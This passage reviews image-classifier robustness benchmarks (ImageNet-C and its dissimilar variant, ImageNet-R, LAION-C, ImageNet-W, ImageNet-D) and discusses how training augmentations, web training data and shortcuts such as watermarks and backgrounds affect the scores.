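Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ to test networks on corruptions unrelated to those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 new corruptions, measured how much each differed from the ImageNet-C ones, and kept the ten that differed most, including checkerboards of blanked-out squares, sparkles, wave patterns and cloudy "plasma". They chose the severities so that the new set would be about as hard for an ordinary network as ImageNet-C, and fixed the procedure before looking at the results of other methods.

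The table gives the gain in accuracy over an ordinary ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the photograph, and ANT adds noise from a second network trained to make the noise as harmful as possible.

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
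| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost some of its advantage on ImageNet-C̄. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it and fell from fifth place to last. It nearly matches AugMix on ImageNet-C but is 4.2 points behind it on ImageNet-C̄. ANT kept part of its lead, but it did worse than the ordinary network on six of the ten new corruptions. Most of its remaining gain comes from a noise pattern that Mintun and colleagues describe as conceptually similar to impulse noise, so even the new set includes a corruption that resembles an old one.

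The new set isn't simply harder, since five strong networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on it, and three did better. But resemblance can't explain every drop, because style transfer lost two thirds of its gain even though it doesn't look much like any of the original corruptions. Selection may also contribute. Researchers developed many of these methods with ImageNet-C as the target, so we should expect smaller gains on any new test.

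### How AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix work

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed their method for unforeseen corruptions. For each training photograph it does the following:

1. It makes three altered copies, each with one to three random edits such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
2. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original.
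3. It repeats this to get a second mixture, and penalises the network if its predictions for the original and the two mixtures differ.

AugMix leaves blur, noise and edits to contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness out of its training augmentations because these could overlap with ImageNet-C. It still lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. The error fell by 18 points on motion blur and 14 on zoom blur, compared with 8 on fog. This fits the observation that overlaying altered copies of an image, as AugMix does, resembles blurring it.

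Resemblance to the test corruptions probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the penalty on differing predictions also helped, and it adds no new kind of image. On CIFAR-10-C, random edits alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing the edited copies cut it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty cut it to 11.2%.

DeepAugment distorts each photograph by passing it through a network that outputs another image. It randomly damages that network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The classifier then trains on the distorted and clean photographs together. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built to enlarge images and one to compress them.

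The two networks also rank differently on the two benchmarks when tested separately. The enlarging network had the lower mean corruption error (64.0% against 67.0%), but the compression network had the lower error on ImageNet-R (58.5% against 60.3%). About three quarters of the enlarging network's lead comes from pixelation and JPEG compression. Its advantage on pixelation makes sense, because enlarging a small picture is closely related to repairing a pixelated one. But training with the compression network didn't help on JPEG images, where the corruption error went from 77% to 78%, so a network whose purpose resembles a test corruption doesn't always improve results on that corruption.

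*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes complex patterns into the training photographs. The patterns are 14,230 pictures of fractals and 4,700 images that strongly activate the early layers of neural networks. PixMix starts with a photograph or an edited copy of it, then adds or multiplies in either a pattern or a newly edited copy of the photograph, up to four times.

### Three methods on three test sets

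Gavrikov and Keuper tested all three methods under the same conditions:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 39.7% | 36.2% |
| AugMix | 50.8% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepAugment | 54.4% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 59.5% | 51.3% | 46.8% |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 53.0% | 59.5% | 40.3% |

DeepAugment combined with AugMix leads PixMix by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C but trails it by 8.2 points on ImageNet-C̄. These two networks are among the most robust of the 48 tested, and they swap order even though the two test sets rank the networks similarly overall (rank correlation 0.93).

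PixMix may itself do well on ImageNet-C̄ because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions. In the experiments of Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, it lowered the average error on ImageNet-C̄ from 61% to 44%. Plasma, concentric waves and single-frequency waves account for about 60% of that gain. These three corruptions look much more like fractals and other repeating patterns than like rotated photographs, and PixMix's average error on them is 48%, against 77% for AugMix. PixMix also beats AugMix on the other seven corruptions, but by much less, at 43% against 48%.

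On ImageNet-C, PixMix lowered the corruption error by an average of 27 points for noise but only 4 for blur, as we would expect from a method that lays patterns over a photograph. Neither noise nor wave patterns are common in renditions, which probably helps explain why PixMix ranks 5th of the 48 networks on ImageNet-C but 18th on ImageNet-R.

Augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that it can overfit to particular types of corruption. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) both test their networks on the dissimilar corruptions as well as the standard ones. Using both sets is a better check than using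 one, but PixMix's results suggest that an augmentation can also resemble the second set.

### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the gains from augmentation are more than familiarity with the test. AugMix and DeepAugment share no operations with ImageNet-C, and every method they tested that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on their 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr. The sizes of those gains give a more mixed picture:

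| Network | Error on the four ImageNet-C blurs | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretrained on about 10 times as much labelled data | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

AugMix beats the larger network and the pretrained one by 4 to 5 points on artificial blur, but all three are within half a point of one another on real blur. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowers the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur, so about a third of the gain carries over to real blur, compared with roughly two thirds for pretraining and for the larger network. We would expect this difference if part of the gain from augmentation came from training on images like the artificial blurs.

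The 7-point gain on real photographs is still important. It is the best result in the comparison and is very unlikely to be chance, since with 1,000 photographs each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Some of the photographs are probably too blurred for any network to recognise, which may limit the possible gain.

### Gains that carry over to renditions

The results on ImageNet-R are stronger evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues, because a cartoon or a sculpture doesn't look like a blurred or noisy photograph. DeepAugment and AugMix together raise accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.6 points. Resemblance between the augmentations and the test images could still contribute, since posterising turns gradual shading into flat areas of colour like those in a cartoon. Mintun and colleagues didn't measure how closely the augmentations resemble renditions.

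The results from Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance might reconcile Hendrycks and colleagues with Taori and colleagues, who found that gains on artificial corruptions seldom carried over to natural changes. The two groups used different natural images, and gains should carry over only when the natural images look like the artificial ones. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

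The combined method gains 18.4 points on ImageNet-C, 11.6 on ImageNet-C̄ and 10.6 on ImageNet-R. If the two smaller gains come from robustness that doesn't depend on the training augmentations resembling the test corruptions, about 7 of the 18.4 points are specific to ImageNet-C. This estimate is rough because a point of accuracy may be harder to gain on one set than on another.

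## Training data that already contain corruptions or renditions

Training images can resemble a test set because of their source, not only because augmentation has altered them. ImageNet's collectors told annotators to leave out drawings and paintings. Collections gathered automatically from the web have no such rule, so they include cartoons, toys, grainy scans and blurred photographs. A model trained on them may already have seen images like those in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C. In that case, its score doesn't mean the same thing as an equal score from a model trained on ImageNet alone.

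### Pretraining with and without renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues found that training data affected performance on ImageNet-R when they compared two kinds of pretraining. One used ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet was drawn, with about 14 million labelled images in 21,000 classes. The other used about a billion Instagram pictures labelled by their hashtags, followed by ordinary training on ImageNet. The Instagram network was a ResNeXt-101, which is larger than ResNet-50 but similar in design.

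| Network | Training | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K first | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet only | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram first | 51.7% | 24.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet with DeepAugment + AugMix | 44.5% | 47.9% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K and on Instagram helped by fairly similar amounts on ImageNet-C, 10.9 and 15.0 points. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered the error by 1.1 points and Instagram pretraining by 33.3. The Instagram network's error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes fell only from 6.2% to 4.1%, so it had not simply become a much better classifier.

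The last two rows show a large reversal between networks with the same architecture. The augmented network leads by 7.2 points on ImageNet-C, and the Instagram network leads by 23.7 points on ImageNet-R. Differences in training data can produce such a reversal even if both networks rely on texture equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the Instagram network had learned from renditions, which are common on Instagram, but they had not examined its training images. They therefore gave more weight to the ImageNet-21K result and concluded that pretraining hardly helps on renditions. But the Instagram collection was about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so its size might explain the Instagram network's gain. To separate the effects of size and content, researchers need to change what a training set contains while keeping its size about the same.

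### Removing images that resemble the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They used it to train CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match.

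They first removed duplicates and near-duplicates within LAION, which left 199.8 million images and barely changed CLIP's accuracy. To compare images, they used a trained CLIP model to turn each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors, s, is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Images with a high s usually share both subject and style.

CLIP did much better on test images that resembled its training images. It recognised 35% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch that had no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-copy in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-R, the shares were 1.0% and 0.3%.

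This correlation may not be causal, because a sketch with many lookalikes online may just be a plain, typical one that any model would find easy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore deleted the lookalikes and trained CLIP again. For each test image t, they set a limit:

limit(t) = the largest s(t, z) over all ImageNet training images z

They removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet's training set. They then added ImageNet's training photographs, with simple captions, to the pruned LAION so that each test image's closest match would be equally similar in both datasets.

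| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Removing training images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by only 3.4 points, and doing the same for all six test sets lowered it by 5.0. Most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained networks remained. An ImageNet-trained network that gets 68% of ordinary photographs right would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, but the CLIP model trained without close matches to that test set recognised 45%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance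 to the test images contributes to CLIP's performance but is not the main cause. They credited the scale and diversity of the training data instead.

That conclusion depends on which images the pruning left behind. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out, it removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left sketches of other animals and objects. It also left many images just below the similarity limit. After pruning for ImageNet-R, the closest LAION match was no closer than ImageNet's, but 7.4 million LAION images had more than 90% of the similarity that the limit allowed, compared with about 121,000 ImageNet photographs. They expected these images to strongly influence CLIP's performance.

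### Removing renditions as a kind

In 2023, the same group thought it impractical to remove every rendition, because it was unclear where to draw the line. Does a photograph of a tattooed arm count, for example? A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew the line by texture and sorted LAION as follows:

1. One annotator labelled 19,000 randomly chosen LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, by the same rule that the group applied to ImageNet-R's images. A tattoo with much of the arm visible was ambiguous.
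2. They trained several automatic classifiers on 13,000 of these images and kept the rest for choosing and testing them.
3. They made the two best classifiers strict, so that about 98% of the validation images that each accepted had the right label.
4. They ran both on the whole deduplicated collection. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The remaining 64% of the collection went into neither set.

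By this strict count, at least 7.9% of LAION's images are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. With the classifiers' normal thresholds, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. ImageNet's few renditions seem to make no difference, since ResNet-50s trained only on its natural images did about as well on rendition tests as those trained on random ImageNet samples of the same size. ImageNet-R therefore still tests networks trained only on ImageNet with unfamiliar kinds of images.

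Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only the mix of natural images and renditions. The table shows average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition sets, after the strict classifiers had removed renditions from the natural sets and natural images from the rendition sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
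|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained only on natural images did slightly better than the random-sample model on natural tests, but less than half as well on renditions. The amount of data can't explain this, because all four models were trained on the same number of images. Adding more photographs did not close the gap either. When the group repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, the natural-only model still had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the random-sample model on most rendition sets.

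The effective robustness results show the same pattern. On new, difficult and oddly angled photographs, the natural-only CLIP kept the ordinary CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained networks of equal clean accuracy, but it lost much of that advantage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It kept some advantage on renditions, so learning from many varied photographs seems to help a little with drawings.

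Because texture defined the two sets, the natural-only model rarely saw an object without its natural texture. After training on 57 million photographs, it failed to recognise most renditions. We would expect this if it relied on texture, though relying on the local shape of real objects could have the same effect.

Two details make the exact size of the effect uncertain. On a test sample with equal numbers of the three kinds, 95% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were natural. LAION-Natural may therefore include some renditions, and if it does, removing them would lower the rendition score further. The group also did not control which objects appear in each set. If the web has many drawings of an object but few photographs of it, the natural-only model had little chance to learn the object, which would exaggerate the effect of style.

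### Why both results can be right

The measurements in the 2023 and 2024 studies are compatible, although the 2024 study describes its findings as a direct challenge to the earlier one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions. The unpruned collection had about 16 million renditions, so most of the clear ones remained after pruning.

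That was probably more than enough. The random sample of 57 million LAION images contained at least 4.5 million renditions (7.9%), and CLIP trained on it was more than twice as accurate on renditions as the model trained only on natural images. The 2023 experiment shows that CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test images, but the 2024 experiment shows that it needs renditions of some sort. "Diversity" is still a reasonable explanation for CLIP's results on ImageNet-R, as long as it includes diversity of style.

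Neither experiment shows how specific that experience has to be. The 2023 study left open whether a model trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can recognise a sketch of a dog. If it can, it has learned something general about how drawings relate to objects, rather than just a second appearance for each class it has seen drawn. Researchers could test this by removing the renditions of half the classes from the training data and comparing the two halves on ImageNet-R.

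The mixing experiments suggest that training on natural images helps models classify renditions, and vice versa. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models trained with the larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests. Still, a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than a much larger number of extra natural images. Renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural-image tests, but the gain soon levelled off.

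They also looked for the mixture that gives the best overall accuracy at a fixed total size. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is between 1:3 and 1:1 according to the paper's text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 according to a figure caption. Only an even mixture falls in both ranges. Any mixture in either range has a much larger share of renditions than LAION does.

### Corruptions on the web

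Web collections also contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. *LAION-C* argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore now familiar to web-trained models. Its developers searched LAION for the corruptions by name and easily found similar images for all four corruption families.

They also compared the datasets using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how different two sets of images are by comparing the overall statistics of the features that a network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new benchmark.

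Their third argument, that models find LAION-C harder, is weaker because an image can be hard without being unfamiliar. The developers chose the strengths of the new distortions so that, at the highest level, either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of a similar average colour.
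- Glitched moves parts of the picture sideways and shifts the colour channels out of line.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes, each with the average colour of the area it covers.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid lighter or darker.

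The glitches and vertical lines destroy much of the texture, and the mosaic and stickers add misleading local detail. A model that relies on small patches should therefore do worse on these than on ImageNet-C's noise or brightness changes.

The test uses 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool, with 273 photographs in each. Nineteen people classified a total of 11,400 distorted images, seeing each for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy for people and some of the models. The average covers all six distortions, including the two without a column.

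| Model or people | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-H) | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
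| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

Several models beat the average person, and EVA-G beats the best human results by 12 points, although people still lead on the mosaic and glitched images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer general-purpose models may do better. The models had probably never seen these distortions, so the results suggest that familiarity with the test images doesn't explain all recent progress on distorted images.

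The models and people made quite different mistakes, so a high score is not evidence that a model recognises objects as people do. EVA-G and BEiT-v2 learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images. The LAION-C paper suggests that this may help when stickers or shapes cover an object.

Many models that do well on ImageNet-C rank differently on LAION-C, which reverses the order of about one pair in six among the 40 compared earlier. Rankings also change greatly between distortions within LAION-C. Among the 16 image classifiers in the main comparison, BEiT-v2-L has the second-highest score on stickers but the second-lowest on geometric shapes, where the modern ResNet-50 beats it. Both distortions cover the object, so success with one unfamiliar distortion is a poor predictor of success even with a similar one.

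The developers also trained the ViT-H version of CLIP on about 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean photographs stayed at about 99%. ImageNet-C's corruptions are much less concentrated in a web collection, so training on one should help less.

How much this exposure helps is unknown, because the study did not remove noisy and blurred images from LAION and retrain. It doesn't guarantee a good score, since SigLIP-B trained on billions of web images and still did far worse than BEiT-L on ImageNet-C. The evidence that web data raise scores is therefore stronger for renditions than for corruptions.

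### Scores of recent models

Developers still report results on both benchmarks for new vision models. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images without labels. To test it, its developers left the network unchanged and trained only a simple final layer on ImageNet's photographs. They report that its accuracy was about 10 points higher on ImageNet-R than that of DINOv2, the strongest earlier model of this type, and about 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch.

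Among the models its developers compared, DINOv3 had the best result on ImageNet-C, but it did only about as well as the strongest other models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Those models included SigLIP 2, which was trained on images with text. Among the 36 models compared earlier, image-text training was also associated with relatively strong results on renditions.

*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for models that classify by matching images with text, and presents these results as strong out-of-distribution generalisation. That description is accurate only if renditions were rare in the training data. High scores alone don't show that they were rare, because CLIP's accuracy on renditions more than doubled when its training images included them.

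DINOv3's test is a little more informative in one respect. The model's final layer learned the class names from photographs, so a correct answer for a cartoon cat means the network represents drawn and photographed cats in similar ways. But the network could have learned that similarity from renditions in its earlier training.

### A good ImageNet-R score with a strong texture bias

The Instagram network shows that a high score on renditions doesn't rule out texture shortcuts. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) tested the same released network on the cue-conflict pictures. Its shape bias was 39.1%, compared with 25.9% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone and 95.9% for people. Three larger Instagram-trained networks had shape biases between 40.6% and 42.8%.

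This network classifies 75.8% of ImageNet-R correctly, yet when shape and texture conflict, about 61% of its answers that match either cue follow texture. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images has a shape bias of 81% but only about 40% accuracy on ImageNet-R. The two networks differ in size as well as training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Instagram's renditions. Still, they show that a network can rank very differently on ImageNet-R and on shape bias.

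The Instagram network may be biased towards texture without depending on it, since it evidently classifies many drawings and toys correctly. But a network that recognises a cartoon zebra could still label a person in striped clothes "zebra". The suppression experiment described earlier gives more direct evidence of how much CLIP depends on texture.

If a web-trained model beats an ImageNet-trained one on ImageNet-R, it may rely less on texture, or its training data may have included more renditions. Comparing models trained on the same images rules out the second explanation. LAION-Natural makes this possible on a large scale because it contains few renditions, so ImageNet-R is again mostly unfamiliar to models trained on it.

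Neither study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested ImageNet-C, so how removing renditions affects that score is unknown. The natural-only model did as well as the others on natural photographs, which suggests that its ImageNet-C score might hardly change. But under the labelling rule, blurred and grainy photographs also counted as renditions if they had lost much of their texture. Removing them would leave fewer such images in the training data, which could lower the model's ImageNet-C score too.

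## Shortcuts that neither test set removes

Texture is only one of the shortcuts a network can learn. A network that recognises drawings well may still identify cows by the grass around them, or boxes by a watermark. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R may not lower its score for this, because neither was designed to separate objects from their usual surroundings.

### When a test set penalises a cue

The same shortcut can raise or lower a score, depending on how the test images use it. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes an experiment with chest X-rays and five diagnostic labels, each with its own symbol. In training, 90% of the X-rays carried symbols, and these matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. The experimenters then made two test sets for each label. The symbol appeared on X-rays of patients with the condition in the first set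 and patients without the condition in the second. A network that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

A test set therefore penalises reliance on a cue only if it breaks or reverses the cue's link to the label. Weakening the link may not be enough. Suppose one model classifies cows and camels using only the background, predicting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, while another uses only the animal and is right 85% of the time.

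| Test photographs with the usual background | Model that uses the background | Model that uses the animal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 85% |
| 90% (link weakened) | 90% | 85% |
| 50% (link broken) | 50% | 85% |
| 5% (link reversed) | 5% | 85% |

The background helps as long as it predicts the correct label more often than the animal does. The same condition applies to texture in the toy model of cue survival.

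ImageNet-C corrupts an image without changing what is in it, so a cow photographed on grass stays on grass, and a classifier can still use the grass to recognize the cow. Corruption could also make the background more useful relative to the animal. If blur lowered the accuracy of a model that used only the animal from 85% to 60%, but lowered that of a model that used only the background from 95% to 85%, the background model's lead would grow from 10 points to 25. The same applies to objects that often appear together, such as a keyboard and a mouse.

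ImageNet-R changes backgrounds unevenly. A painting of a cow may well include a field, so the grass still helps. A cow drawn on blank paper has no background, so a model that relied on grass would lose accuracy, but there would be no misleading background to push it towards a wrong answer. That loss would look the same in the overall score as one caused by missing texture.

### The carton watermark

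Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied how ImageNet networks use watermarks as a shortcut to recognise cartons. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Li and colleagues present the shortcut as their own discovery, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier study with finding it in VGG-16. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that the watermarks also affect many other ImageNet classes.

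ImageNet-C is made from ImageNet's validation photographs, and none of the carton photographs among them has the watermark. A network that relies on the watermark may therefore miss some cartons, but almost nothing in ImageNet-C would make it mistake other objects for cartons. ResNet-50 recognises 48% of the carton photographs, compared with 76% of all validation photographs. Even if the watermark explained that whole difference, it would change the average over 1,000 classes by only 0.03 percentage points.

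To expose the shortcut, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every validation photograph. Because the watermark now appears on photographs of goldfish and pencil sharpeners as well as cartons, it no longer indicates the class.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-W | Change in carton accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
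| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | +40 points |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 60.1% | 42.8% | +52 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 60.7% | +36 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | 73.4% | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | 72.1% | +12 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models tested. The carton shortcut probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the watermark also covers the middle of the picture, where the object often is. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, much less than its 26.7-point drop in accuracy. For CLIP, that probability barely rose.

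The change in carton accuracy is better evidence, because the watermark covers part of the carton and should make it harder to recognise. But ResNet-50 recognised 20 more of the 50 cartons with the watermark than without it, and CLIP recognised six more. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, so training on web images doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut.

The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images has the largest increase, although it relies far less on texture than an ordinary ResNet-50. Its higher score on ImageNet-R is therefore not evidence that it has stopped using shortcuts in general.

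### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues named their paper after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They tested whether making a network rely less on one shortcut makes it rely more on another. Their test used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the second object each independently matched the type of car 95% of the time.

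They then measured how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both of these cues pointed to the wrong type of car. Several of the networks were trained with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group of images the network currently handles worst. GroupDRO needs labels for the cues to form the groups.

| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
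| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for only one cue, GroupDRO greatly reduced reliance on that cue but more than doubled the loss from the other, probably because the other cue still predicted the type of car in 95% of the training pictures and so was the easiest substitute. With labels for both cues, the network lost less on every measure, but real datasets rarely have a complete list of shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that edited training images, too, can cover only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that there is no theory of when fixing one shortcut makes another worse.

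Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet by retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. They used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, and measured reliance on backgrounds as the drop in accuracy when the new backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class. The figures are in percentage points, and the ImageNet-R column compares renditions with photographs of the same 200 classes.

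| Last-layer training | Drop on ImageNet-W | Rise in carton accuracy | Drop on ImageNet-R | Drop with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermarked images | 5.8 | 14 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Stylised images | 25.9 | 36 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| AugMix | 23.4 | 38 | 54.9 | 5.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

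Training on watermarked images removed most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-W but did not change the results on ImageNet-R. Two networks can therefore have the same gap on ImageNet-R and still differ by 20 points in how much accuracy they lose when a watermark is added.

The evidence that one shortcut grows as another shrinks is much weaker here than on UrbanCars. Stylised images raised the carton figure from 30 to 36, a difference of three photographs, and the background figure by half a point. Such small changes could be due to chance.

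The last row is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, plus another that predicts which kind of change a test image has undergone and weights the others accordingly. It reduced reliance on all three shortcuts, but only because its designers already knew what the shortcuts were. Part of its success on ImageNet-W also comes from training on images with similar watermarks.

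A larger effect appeared in a ViT-B/16 trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with only its last layer trained on ImageNet. It lost 19.8 points on ImageNet-R, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But it lost 10.4 points on random backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet network. Someone comparing the two by their ImageNet-R gap would prefer the Instagram network and miss that it depends about twice as much on backgrounds. Training the whole Instagram network on ImageNet reduced its background loss to 4.4 points and raised its ImageNet-R loss to 29.6, so the Instagram pictures alone don't explain the larger background loss.

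### Generated images with unusual backgrounds

Image generators can put an object almost anywhere. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures from short descriptions such as "a backpack in the wheat field". They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

Most of these pictures were easy to classify. A version of CLIP recognised 96% of those with varied backgrounds and 94% of those with varied textures or materials, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 all misclassified. People then checked that the pictures were clear and correctly labelled. This left 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

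Other networks also did badly on them. ResNet-101 scored 12.6%, down from 67.7% on ImageNet, and a CLIP model that was not used in the selection scored 21.9%, down from 68.0%. MiniGPT-4, which answers questions about pictures, scored about 72%, but it only had to choose between the right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would have scored 50%.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, methods that help on ImageNet-C gave no gain on ImageNet-D. DeepAugment, for example, considerably lowered the mean corruption error but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-D. We would expect this if backgrounds were the problem, because DeepAugment distorts the whole photograph and leaves each object in its usual place. A bench in a distorted training photograph is still in a park, which doesn't prepare a network for a bench in a swimming pool.

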